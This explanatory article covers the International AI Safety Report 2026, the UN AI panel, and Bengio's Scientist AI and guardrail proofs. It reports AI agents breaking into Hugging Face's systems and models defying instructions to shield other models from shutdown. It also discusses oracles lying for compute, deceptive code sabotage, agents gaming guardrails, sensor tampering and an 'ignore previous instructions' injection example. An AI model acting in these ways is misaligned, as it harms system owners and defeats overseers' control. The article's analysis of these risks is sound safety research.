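Telling a model to succeed at all costs invites extreme behaviour, so the experiment is better evidence of what a model can do than of what it would do unprompted. The writers allowed for this by treating ability and tendency as separate conditions. They concluded that the evidence had grown but was still too limited to determine whether today's behaviour would develop into loss of control.

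The International AI Safety Report better explained why experts still disagreed. It traced the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will use them. For someone who doubts that agents will ever manage long projects, improvements in planning are therefore more relevant than new examples of deception.

The loss-of-control chapters give no proportions, so readers still cannot tell whether "some experts" means a handful of people or half the field. The interim edition also let panel members publish objections under their own names, though only Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, did so. Neither full edition lists a section for such objections in its contents, so readers can't tell whether any panel members still disagreed with the text.

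Part of the International AI Safety Report 2026 was soon out of date. The report had found only rudimentary forms of the behaviour that could lead to loss of control, in specific laboratory settings, and said that models usually failed in basic ways or were caught. Five months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The report's main conclusion still held, because it defines loss of control as occurring when regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and the companies stopped the attack within days. But agents could already do more outside the laboratory than a reader of the February chapter would have expected.

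### Which governments backed the 2026 edition

Twenty-nine countries nominated panel members for the 2026 edition. They included China, India, Japan, Brazil, Nigeria, Britain, France and Germany. The United States, which had taken part in the two earlier editions, was the only country to leave the panel.

Bengio confirmed that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. It is unclear whether the US objected to the content or was simply withdrawing from international agreements. It had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. The Department of Commerce did not respond to a request for comment.

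The US government's absence had little effect on the text. Scientists at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology contributed, and the largest American developers reviewed the draft. The political effect could be greater, because most leading AI companies are American and the US government has the most direct authority over them. If it rejects the report, other governments can still use the findings but will find it harder to act on them together.

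A government could also back the report without accepting its findings. China nominated a scientist, for example, but this did not commit it to any statement about risk. The IPCC's line-by-line approval process would have required every government to agree explicitly, but it might have let the United States block the 2026 edition.

### How governments have used it

Governments have mainly used the report to prepare for summits. Its organisers presented the interim edition in Seoul and published the two full editions shortly before the meetings in Paris and Delhi. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote in a foreword that the 2026 edition was meant to help policymakers and others shape national strategies. The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* predicted that this edition would help frame the debate in Delhi.

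Some governments also circulate the report in their own countries. *International AI safety report 2026*, from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises the findings and names the country's panel member. None of these uses shows that the report changed a law. The EU's code of practice, which Bengio helped to draft, covers loss of control, but its drafters had many other sources.

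The International AI Safety Report has influenced how officials describe the difficulty of deciding when to regulate AI. It uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face when AI changes faster than researchers can study it. They may adopt rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. Several companies faced the same problem in 2025. They could not establish whether their new models would help a novice make a biological weapon, so they added safeguards before release.

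In July 2026 a UN panel co-chaired by Bengio described the same problem to member states. In a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. The idea had reached a wider group of governments, but because Bengio led both projects, the warning is weak evidence that others had adopted the idea independently.

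### Criticism of its balance, scope and speed

In his published objection to the interim edition, Seoighe called its tone "excessively negative". He acknowledged that the text described the future of AI as open. But he thought the language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which might make policymakers less likely to act on the report.

Bengio had written in the same edition that a balanced discussion was especially important to him. The writers respond to complaints about balance by saying that they set out to assess risks and do not attempt a full account of AI's benefits. This is reasonable for a safety report, but a minister deciding whether hospitals should use an AI system must also find out elsewhere how many patients it would help.

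Seoighe also wanted the next edition to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people receive, along with ways to reduce harm through regulation. He considered the lack of human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio's own list of possible improvements included more on the environment and on countries that share little in AI's benefits. The first full edition had chapters on both subjects, as well as on bias, privacy and copyright.

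The 2026 report narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", which arise from the most capable systems, and dropped bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Bengio explained that independent analysis was most valuable where uncertainty was high, and that a narrower report would complement the work of the UN panel. The change made room for forecasts and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration.

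The division of labour makes sense if governments read both reports. A government that reads only Bengio's will now learn a lot about loss of control and much less about discrimination, which has already harmed people. The narrower scope is also closer to Bengio's own priorities since 2023, which makes it easier to accuse the report of reflecting its chair's interests. But the writers kept chapters on jobs, unreliable systems and human autonomy, and they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation.

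Bengio and his lead writers made the criticism about speed themselves. Models released in early 2024 correctly answered less than 5 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems in more than 100 fields. The October 2025 update put the best score at about 26 per cent. A government relying on the earlier figure would have badly underestimated the newest models.

The Key Updates shorten the delay but probably receive less scrutiny. The October update lists the advisory panel and senior advisers but, unlike the full editions, names no companies or civil society organisations as reviewers. Some evidence also takes years to collect, however quickly the findings are published. Researchers can test a new model within days but need much longer to find out whether companies that use it hire fewer graduates.

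### The UN scientific panel

Bengio also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that a UN advisory body had recommended a scientific panel in 2024. It also reports that the United States strongly opposed all multilateral AI governance initiatives in a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue, an annual meeting on AI.

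The panel has 40 experts from all regions and a mandate from an assembly of 193 countries, whereas the International AI Safety Report began with 30 countries that Britain had invited. The panel also covers much more. Its preliminary report, published on 1 July 2026, assessed AI's opportunities as well as its risks in seven subject areas, including health and education, the economy, human rights and democracy, and child safety. The broader scope meets several of Seoighe's requests, but 40 people cannot examine every subject in as much depth as a larger team that concentrates on a few.

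The panel also has a more direct route to governments than the International AI Safety Report, which depends on a series of summits, each with a different host. The panel's report informed the first session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva that July, which Brookings describes as a meeting of all 193 member states.

On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The February report gave the same three conditions. The computers the agents broke into were real, but OpenAI was testing the agents when they attacked, so Bengio's contrast needs qualifying.

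The brief defines loss of control more broadly than the February report did. The panel applies the term when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, even if they could regain control at a moderate cost. The July attack comes much closer to meeting this definition than the old one. A reader who compares the two documents could therefore think the danger has changed more than the evidence supports.

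Its conclusions are also blunter. The panel found that stopping the attack gave no assurance that people could reliably control AI agents, and wrote that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It separated what had happened from what might follow, and did not predict a severe loss of control. The panel published an unedited version of the brief so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York that week.

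Two days later Bengio addressed the Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) introduced him as the panel's co-chair and then listed his proposals, including international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. Readers could easily have mistaken his personal proposals for conclusions of the 40 experts.

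## Designing an AI that predicts but does not pursue goals

In May 2023, Bengio first described Scientist AI, his design for an AI without goals of its own. He and colleagues set out a research plan in February 2025, and he published a more exact design in July 2026. The 2026 paper contains proofs and arguments but no experiments.

Bengio wants to build a system that can answer questions about anything, including what people and other AI systems will do, without trying to influence what it predicts. He used a climate model as his example when he explained the design on the 80,000 Hours podcast in spring 2026. A good climate model can predict that burning more coal will cause droughts, but it does nothing to cause or prevent them.

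### The three ingredients of agency

In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues divide agency into three parts, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it, affordances are the actions open to a system, and goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when everything else is equal. They argue that a system needs all three to threaten human control, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, removes goal-directedness and also limits affordances, so that a failure in either restriction does less damage.

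A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has no such preference if its developers train it only to match its probabilities to the labels. It would acquire one if they artificially gave cats twice as much weight as dogs. Under this definition, engineers can look for the source of unwanted goals in the training, because any preference has to come from there.

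Scientist AI has few ways to affect the world because it can only output probabilities. Each question has a single correct answer, given the data and the prior, so the system cannot choose an answer for its effect. It also keeps no memory between questions, and pursuing a goal over time requires some record of it. But a real neural network only approximates the correct answer, and its errors leave some room to influence events. Even a correct probability can change events if people act on it. The case for safety therefore depends mostly on removing goals.

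Bengio thinks AI systems acquire unwanted goals by imitating people and by being trained with rewards. In some experiments, language models have broken instructions to protect other models from shutdown. He told 80,000 Hours that rewards do not easily explain this behaviour, since protecting another model brings no obvious benefit. He thinks models picked it up from human text, because people often protect others like themselves. Scientist AI addresses imitation through contextualization, which distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true" in the training data.

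Scientist AI's training follows a principle called consequence invariance, which means developers train the system on a fixed set of past data and never reward a prediction for what happens because of it. Earlier researchers had considered "oracles", AI systems that only answer questions, but Bengio says they assumed developers would reward an oracle for accurate predictions in the future. Such an oracle could earn more reward by lying now if the lie brought it more computing power or made the world easier to predict. Developers of Scientist AI could add new observations to later training data, but only as ordinary records of what happened.

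### From the 2023 post to GFlowNets

Bengio's *AI Scientists* described two neural networks. The first, which he called the AI Scientist, would read the scientific literature and other observations and propose theories, like a physicist who never does an experiment. It would then train a second network to answer questions. He called the second network the AI Agent because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and act on its answers. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI and suggested banning powerful autonomous systems unless their developers had proved them safe.

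The current version of the post on Bengio's website also proposes rejecting any action whose probability of major harm exceeds a tiny limit. He may have added that idea after May 2023, because he has revised the post. *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"* quotes a passage from the 7 May 2023 version that differs from the current wording.

Both networks were meant to approximate a Bayesian posterior, which gives more weight to simple theories that explain the data well. In the 2025 paper, a theory's prior probability falls exponentially with its length. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory that takes ten more bits to write down than another starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. To end up with equal weight, it has to give the data about a thousand times the probability that the shorter theory does.

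Bayes' rule requires a sum over all the hypotheses. With the car that would not start, there were only two hypotheses to consider, but nobody could list every possible scientific theory. GFlowNets (generative flow networks) avoid the need for such a list. A GFlowNet learns to produce candidate explanations at rates proportional to their scores. An explanation's score can be its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the data under that explanation.

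Suppose a heater has overheated and three explanations have scores of 6, 3 and 1. A system trained to maximise the score can learn to give the first explanation every time. A perfectly trained GFlowNet would give the three explanations 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, which are their posterior probabilities. If only the third explanation implies that leaving the heater on overnight will start a fire, the GFlowNet should put the risk of fire at 10 per cent. A system that used only the first explanation would put it at zero.

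By 2022 Bengio and his collaborators had used GFlowNets to sample possible causal models from data. The 2025 paper acknowledges that researchers had tried these methods only on specialised theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models to handle. The 2026 design does not depend on GFlowNets, and developers could use any training objective that is minimised only when the network's answers match the posterior. Bengio and his co-authors kept the idea of sampling a few relevant explanations instead of going through them all.

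The 2025 version had a world model that would generate theories and an inference machine that would learn to answer questions, partly from examples the world model made up. This separated the two jobs, as Bengio and Hu had wanted to do in 2023. Bengio and his co-authors expected the design to need less real data, because developers would need only enough observations to identify the right theories and could then generate more examples from those theories.

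The parts changed names and duties between versions:

| Job | May 2023 | February 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose explanations | AI Scientist | World model | Explainer |
| Answer questions | AI Agent | Inference machine | Predictor |
| Act in the world | Banned unless proven safe | Other agents, behind a guardrail | Scaffold, behind a guardrail |

### Ingest: recording who said what

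*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into three stages, called ingest, predict and deploy. The ingest stage turns raw documents into statements that are definitely true or false.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, explain contextualization using a sentence like "Our heater is safe" from a company's website. Software would rewrite it as "Company X stated on 3 March that its heater is safe", which is true even if the heater is dangerous. Whether the heater is safe becomes a separate statement. Statisticians call it a latent variable, meaning the system has to infer it because the data do not show it directly.

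Every record is either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, a program's output, or a proven statement. A communication act records that a particular person or organisation said something, with the source, place and time. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true or false. The software treats a text as a communication act unless it has a strong reason not to, so even a published scientific theory goes into the data as something that scientists claimed.

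The same rewriting could protect the system from some attacks. Attackers sometimes hide an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" in a web page, hoping an AI model will obey it. Contextualization turns the instruction into only a record that someone wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect the protection to be partial, because an attacker could also manipulate large parts of the training data or the software that rewrites it.

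Bengio told 80,000 Hours that computer programs and computer-checked proofs would be easy sources of verified facts. Training on theorems helps teach the network a form of words for things that are true, which people can then use to ask about unrelated subjects, such as heaters. For subjects with few verified facts, the design adds a rule that whenever someone has claimed X, the possible explanations for the claim must include "X is true". The network therefore has to give X a probability even if nobody has verified it.

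A distinction learned largely from mathematics and software may not carry over to politics or psychology. If it doesn't, Bengio expects the system to give uncertain answers, far from 0 or 1. That would be a fairly safe way to fail. It would be more dangerous if the network learned to treat "X is true" as "most people say X" and repeated common errors with confidence. The 2026 paper treats the distinction carrying over as an assumption that developers must test, for example by checking whether paraphrasing or translating a question changes the answer.

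Bengio and colleagues list requirements for contextualization but do not provide an algorithm. Many cases will be hard to classify. For example, a laboratory's report that the heater reached 90°C contains a measurement but is also a claim by the laboratory. Bengio has suggested that scientific observations may need their own phrasing, since instruments can be imprecise and experimenters can cheat.

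Bengio agreed with his interviewer that, for an early version, existing language models could label the data with some human oversight. He is "pretty sure" that a small percentage of errors would make little difference. That is plausible if the errors are scattered, because other evidence would tend to correct them. But if the labelling model consistently treated one kind of source as factual, the errors would all point in the same direction.

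### Predict: a direct estimate or an average over explanations

The Predictor takes a statement, y, and a context, x, and estimates the probability that y is true given x, written as Q(y | x) in the 2026 paper. In the heater example, y is "the heater is safe" and x might include the company's statement.

The company's claim is weak evidence, because the company would probably make it in any case. Suppose that 80 per cent of similar heaters are safe, and that manufacturers call their product safe in 99 per cent of cases when it is and 90 per cent when it isn't. The posterior probability that this heater is safe is:

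(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.792 / 0.972 ≈ 0.81

The claim raises the probability by only about one percentage point. A regulator's statement would count for more if regulators rarely called dangerous heaters safe. Contextualization therefore keeps the source with each claim.

The Predictor can give an estimate directly, in one quick pass through the neural network, which Bengio and his co-authors compare to fast, intuitive System 1 thinking. For a slower and usually better answer, another network, the Explainer, generates statements that might help explain the matter, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true.

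For example, the Explainer might propose "the heater passed an independent overheating test". Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 70 per cent. If the heater passed, the Predictor puts the chance that it is safe at 95 per cent, and if it did not pass, at 40 per cent. The average is:

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.785

This is slightly lower than the direct estimate of 81 per cent. Both figures estimate the same probability from the same evidence, so they should agree, and training penalises such inconsistencies. In practice the Explainer would propose several sets of statements and the system would average over a sample of them.

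The Explainer cannot make a statement more probable by proposing it. LawZero describes this arrangement as a generator "held accountable by a neutral estimator". The arrangement also lets users see the reasoning. Someone who knew that the heater had failed the test could see that the answer relied on a 70 per cent chance of a pass, and discount the answer. Users would still not see any knowledge that the network could not express in words. Current models can also write out a chain of thought, but the steps do not come with probabilities that must be consistent with each other. Bengio thinks this structure could make Scientist AI more capable than current models as well as safer, though experiments are needed to test this.

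### Deploy: the scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold is the software that connects the Predictor to the outside world. It puts a user's question into the right form, calls the Predictor, and releases or withholds the answer. For that last step, it relies partly on the guardrail, which uses the same Predictor to answer a question about harm.

Suppose a shopper asks whether the heater is safe. Before showing the answer of 79 per cent, the scaffold gets two more estimates from the Predictor: the probability of a serious fire if it releases the answer, and the probability if it abstains. Say these are 0.01 and 0.001, because some shoppers would read 79 per cent as approval and leave the heater on overnight. The guardrail compares them in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so the excess is:

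ln(0.01 / 0.99) − ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −4.60 + 6.91 = 2.31

The scaffold withholds the answer if the excess is at least α, a limit that people set in advance. It would withhold this answer if α were 2 and release it if α were 3. If answering made a fire less likely, the scaffold would count the excess as zero and release the answer. In 2024 Bengio and other colleagues had proposed a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm for cases where nobody knows which theory is correct.

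Log-odds measure roughly how many times more likely a rare harm becomes, so a fixed limit can give strange results. With α at 2, the scaffold would withhold an answer that raised the probability of a fire from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000, because the excess is 2.3. But it would release an answer that raised it from 20 to 50 per cent, because the excess is about 1.4. Developers would need to vary the limit with the circumstances or add a limit on the total probability of harm. Bengio thinks society should choose the threshold, and expects it to depend on the kind of harm.

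Small risks can also add up. Three answers that each raised the log-odds of harm by 1 would all pass a limit of 2. If their effects accumulated, they would multiply the odds by about 20, raising the probability of harm from 0.1 per cent to about 2 per cent. The 2026 paper therefore sets a separate limit for everything the system releases over time. It acknowledges that checking answers one by one does not guarantee that the total stays below this limit, and leaves how to divide up the permitted risk for future work.

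The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is usually reasonable when someone asks about a heater but much less so when software is halfway through restarting a power station. In that case, the developers would have to define a safe fallback.

Some predictions change the events they describe. If the system published a 90 per cent chance that Company X would recall its heater, inspectors might investigate and make a recall likely. If it published 10 per cent, they might not investigate, and the company might never recall the heater. Both predictions could be accurate. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested that the system answer as if it did not exist or could not affect the outcome. In the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would happen if the scaffold released a particular figure, and the scaffold looks for a figure that would still be correct after its release. If several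 figures qualify, choosing one means choosing between possible futures, and the scaffold does this by rules written in code that auditors can read, such as preferring the figure with the lowest risk of harm.

### Three intended uses

Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to help human researchers, act as a guardrail for other AI systems and help people build more intelligent AI safely.

For researchers, it could propose hypotheses and identify the most informative experiment. Suppose one theory predicts that a heater part will melt at 80°C and another predicts 120°C. Heating the part to 60°C wouldn't help researchers choose between the theories, because both predict that it will survive. Heating it to 100°C would, because only the first theory predicts that it will melt. A system that can estimate the probability of each result under each theory can calculate how much an experiment is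 likely to reveal, and people can then decide whether to run the experiment.

The Predictor's most immediate use is as a guardrail for existing agents. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other software would compare these estimates with preset limits and then allow the installation, block it or ask a person to review it. Lu and Bengio, who wrote this after the attack on Hugging Face, also want strict control over an agent's permissions and separate monitoring that the agent cannot detect.

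The first guardrails would probably be existing language models trained further on contextualized data. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but Bengio told 80,000 Hours that such systems would lose the mathematical guarantees, which apply only to a model trained from scratch. He hopes experiments will show that this further training makes models more honest without making them less capable.

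It is also unclear how powerful a guardrail has to be. In the 2025 paper, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so that the AI cannot easily get round it. In the 2026 interview, Bengio suggested that a guardrail would need less computing power because predicting harm is a more specialised task. This may be true when the harm is obvious, as in a plan to delete a company's files, but it is harder to believe for a subtle flaw in a long computer program, which could take as much skill to find as the program took to write.

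Because of such flaws, the third use is helping to design new AI systems. AI companies want AI systems to do this work, and Bengio fears that a deceptive one could plant hidden weaknesses in code too complicated for people to check. He would rather have an honest system do it. This is the most demanding of the three uses, because people would depend most on the Predictor when its answers were hardest to check.

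### The objection that tools become agents

A common objection to proposals like this is that people turn useful tools into agents. If a program gives excellent advice, its owner can save time and wages by letting it act on that advice. Turning Scientist AI into an agent would take little extra code. Another program could query the Predictor for the available action most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out, report the result and repeat the process. Bengio recognised this possibility in 2023, when he named the question-answering network the AI Agent, and the 2025 paper describes the same procedure as a risk.

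Bengio now wants to build agents. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* (2025), he had already described non-agentic AI as a possible first step towards safe agents. In the 2026 interview, he said he could have explained this better, since he had focused on predictors when companies and their customers wanted agents.

His main answer is that such an agent's goals would be in the scaffold, where people could read and change them, while the Predictor would still have none. This is better than having goals in a neural network's weights, but a readable goal may still be badly worded, like the delivery company's rule about drivers' hours. The Predictor would help by considering several readings of an instruction. If it gave a 10 per cent probability to a reading of "harm" under which a plan was certain to be harmful, it would estimate the risk at 10 per cent or more, even if another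 reading seemed more natural.

An agent might also find plans that its guardrail wrongly approves. If the guardrail misses 1 per cent of 1,000 dangerous plans, ten will pass, and training that rewards the agent for getting plans approved could lead it to those ten. Bengio proposes having one neural network both choose actions and estimate harm. Developers would train the two abilities together and avoid pushing the search for good plans into areas where the harm estimates are unreliable.

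He told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics would give this agent the same safety guarantees. The theorem in the paper that followed in July 2026 concerns how unlikely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor. It does not establish the safety of agents built on top of the Predictor, which the paper leaves for future work.

Competition could undermine the design even if the theory is correct. The 2026 paper allows the scaffold to search databases or run programs to improve an answer, as long as any new documents go through contextualization first, but it does not allow developers to train the Predictor by rewarding it for what its own actions achieve. Companies have relied heavily on that method, reinforcement learning, to make their agents competent. Bengio's interviewer pointed out that knowledgeable models had struggled with web pages until developers gave them a lot of extra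 training. Bengio replied that the Predictor could learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next.

Researchers would have to show that this works about as well as practice with rewards. If it doesn't, a company could gain an advantage by adding the rewards back, and its system would then no longer meet the conditions for the guarantees. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, also reports that critics worry Scientist AI could arrive too late to matter, because leading models are advancing so fast and cost so much to match.

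The design cannot stop someone who wants to build a dangerous agent. Bengio acknowledges that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to preserve itself. For such cases he relies on security measures, laws and international agreements.

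## Estimating the risk of an action before allowing it

Scientist AI's guardrail blocks an action that is too likely to cause harm, but theories of the world that fit the same data can imply different probabilities of harm. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues derived upper limits on the risk without needing to know which theory is true.

*Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* proposes assessing each action just before it happens. In it, Bengio describes ordinary safety tests as "spot checks", because testers try a few cases and infer how the system will behave in all the others, whereas a guardrail only has to judge the action about to be taken.

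The paper compares the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of risk, the result can be low even when the member who is right foresees a disaster. Following the most alarmed member would be safe, because the member who is right cannot be more alarmed. But someone can invent a theory in which almost any action ends badly, so this rule would block nearly every action. Bengio and his co-authors therefore look for a theory that is pessimistic but still plausible, as measured by the Bayesian posterior.

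### A worked example

Suppose the software that runs a water network proposes opening a valve, and the harm to avoid is a flooded street. Three theories fit the records so far:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of a flood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pipe | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.0070 |
| Worn seal | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Cracked pipe | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.0300 |

The products add up to 0.0495, so the average risk is about 5 per cent. If the operators set a limit of 10 per cent, a guardrail that used the average would let the software open the valve.

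The paper's rule for independent data instead selects the theory τ with the largest product:

P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D)

D stands for the data, and x for the action and its circumstances. The rule selects the cracked-pipe theory. The guardrail then compares that theory's own probability of a flood, 0.60, with the limit of 0.10 and blocks the action. The rule uses the product, 0.03, only to choose the theory. If the guardrail compared 0.03 with the limit, it would allow the valve to open.

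### The guarantee for independent data

The guarantee for this rule requires the observations to be independent draws from a fixed distribution. The theories must form a list, which can be infinite, and no two can predict the same distribution of data. The true theory must be on the list and have a prior above zero. Under these conditions, after some number of observations, the true probability of harm will almost surely never exceed the probability under the selected theory.

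The proof relies on the true theory's posterior tending towards 1 as observations accumulate, which happens because that theory generated the data. The true theory therefore eventually becomes the most probable and remains so. Let p and h be its posterior and harm probability, and let q and g be those of the selected theory. The selected theory has the largest product of posterior and harm probability, so qg ≥ ph. Once the true theory is the most probable, p ≥ q, so pg ≥ qg ≥ ph. Dividing by p gives g ≥ h.

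An average of the theories' risk estimates, weighted by their posteriors, can be lower than the true risk. Suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.60 and gives a risk of 0.15, while all the others give zero. The average is 0.09, so the action passes a limit of 0.10 even though its true risk is higher. The rule selects the true theory and blocks the action because 0.15 is above the limit.

But the guarantee applies only once the true theory has the highest posterior. In the water example, that means it applies if the pipe is sound, when the average would have been safe anyway. If the pipe is cracked, the rule still gives the right answer, but only because of the particular numbers chosen. With posteriors of 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02, the products would be 0.0073, 0.0125 and 0.0120, so the rule would select the worn seal, put the risk at 5 per cent and open the valve on a cracked pipe. Bengio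 raised this problem in the abstract for his GS AI seminars talk, *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, asking what could go wrong if the true theory is "a minority voice" about harm.

The theorem also doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Theories that predict nearly the same data take more observations to distinguish, and a guardrail cannot determine from the posterior alone whether the most probable theory is the true one.

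### The general case

An agent's observations are rarely independent, since what it does now affects what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues prove a result for this case that holds even when the true theory has only a minority of the probability. The true theory must still be among those considered and have a positive prior, but each observation can depend on earlier ones in any way.

They first show that, for any chosen chance of failure δ, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the true theory's posterior never drops below δ times its prior. If the three theories about the pipe started with equal priors of 1/3 and δ is 0.1, there is at least a 90% chance that the true theory's posterior never drops below 1/30, or about 0.033.

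This works because the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise on average. It starts at 3 in this example, so the chance that it ever reaches 30 is at most 1 in 10. The paper compares it to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If that price had more than a 1 in 10 chance of rising tenfold, buying the share and waiting would be profitable on average.

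The guardrail can therefore use the highest harm probability given by any theory that is still plausible enough. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the limit α in the 2026 guardrail.) If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, no action in the whole run has a true risk above the highest harm probability that the kept theories give for it.

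In the water example, α could be 0.03. The cracked-pipe hypothesis has a posterior of 0.05, so it stays in the set, and the guardrail blocks the action because the highest risk in the set is 0.60. If its posterior were 0.02, the hypothesis would drop out and the valve would open. The operators accepted a 10 per cent chance of such a failure when they chose δ. If they had chosen 5 per cent, α would have to be below 0.017, and the hypothesis would stay in even with a posterior of 0.02.

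The paper also gives a weaker bound that doesn't require a set of theories. This bound is the largest product divided by δ times the true theory's prior. Here that is 0.03 / 0.033, or a 90 per cent risk. With δ at 5 per cent, the bound would be 180 per cent, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 100 per cent.

The stronger bound becomes very conservative when there are many theories. With a million equally likely theories and δ at 0.1, the guardrail would have to use an α below 1 in 10 million, so a theory with almost no support could block an action. The developers also do not know which theory is true, so they do not know its prior and would have to assume a minimum value for that prior to use the guarantee.

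### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and his co-authors tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms, known as a bandit problem. Each arm had a random subset of ten possible features, and its average payout was the number of its features that also appeared on a hidden list. The agent had to infer the list from individual payouts, which varied randomly around the average. It started with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible list.

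If a payout went above a threshold, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the threshold at about the average payout they expected from the best arm, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. They intended this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. An episode also ended after 25 turns or if the guardrail rejected every arm. They ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several risk limits.

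| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Cheating" | The true probability | Almost no explosions at low limits, many at 0.1 |
| Average | All theories, weighted by posterior | No explosions at low limits, many at higher ones |
| Largest product | The selected theory's estimate | Very cautious |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | The highest in a large set | Few explosions and little reward |
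| Plausible set, α near 1 | The highest in a small set | Many explosions, and more reward up to a point |

In the experiment, α controlled a trade-off between harm and reward. A low α made the guardrail reject almost every arm, even at the higher risk limits. A high α let the agent earn more, but at a limit of 0.1 the explosions came early enough to begin reducing its earnings.

The experiment does not show that the plausible set works better than a simple average. At intermediate values of α, the two performed similarly, and the plausible set sometimes led to both more explosions and less reward. The largest-product rule was safe here, even though the data violated its assumptions, because it rejected many actions.

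Even the cheating guardrail, which was given the true risk of every arm, failed at a limit of 0.1, because an agent that takes a 10 per cent risk on each of 25 turns has a 93 per cent chance of an explosion.

In a separate test without a guardrail, the researchers measured how often the plausible set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but the true theory's prior was 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no guarantee once α is above about 0.001. For arms with a true risk of 50 per cent, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The good overall record came from the less dangerous arms, where a mistake would have mattered less.

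### What the guarantees require

The hardest condition to meet is that the true theory must be on the list. The paper uses a fair coin to show what can happen when it isn't. The only theories on the list are that the coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time and that it lands heads 40 per cent of the time. The posterior keeps swinging between near-certainty in one wrong theory and near-certainty in the other, however many times someone tosses the coin.

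Nobody has a complete theory of a hospital or a power grid, let alone of the world. The online essay *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* calls the paper careful and honest about its assumptions, but questions whether anyone can enforce the boundary of such a guarantee without assuming what the guarantee was supposed to establish. For an open-ended agent, this is probably impossible, because checking that the list of theories includes the true one would require already knowing the truth. The guarantees are more convincing for a narrow system, such as a pump with a few known ways to fail.

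Someone also has to define harm and supply data about it. The paper treats harm as an event that either happens or does not, and leaves the source of the data to future work. An agent might also tamper with the records, for example by disabling a flood sensor. One theory might predict real floods, and another only the floods the sensor records. No amount of data can distinguish the two while the sensor works. Once it fails, the false records are evidence against the theory about real floods. With a small enough α, the plausible set would probably contain both theories until the first failure. If disabling the sensor is also a harm under the theory about real floods, the guardrail could block the first attempt.

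The calculations are also infeasible for realistic problems. The paper assumes a Bayesian "oracle" that can supply the posteriors, and building one is most of the difficulty. The researchers could calculate everything exactly for 1,024 theories, but a general-purpose system would need a neural network to estimate the posteriors, and finding the set of plausible theories is even harder.

Bengio argues that more computing power would help, because it brings the network's estimates closer to the true posterior. This would be an advantage, since more computing power usually makes a misaligned system more dangerous. But more computing power cannot add a missing theory to the list, correct a bad definition of harm or supply observations that nobody has made.

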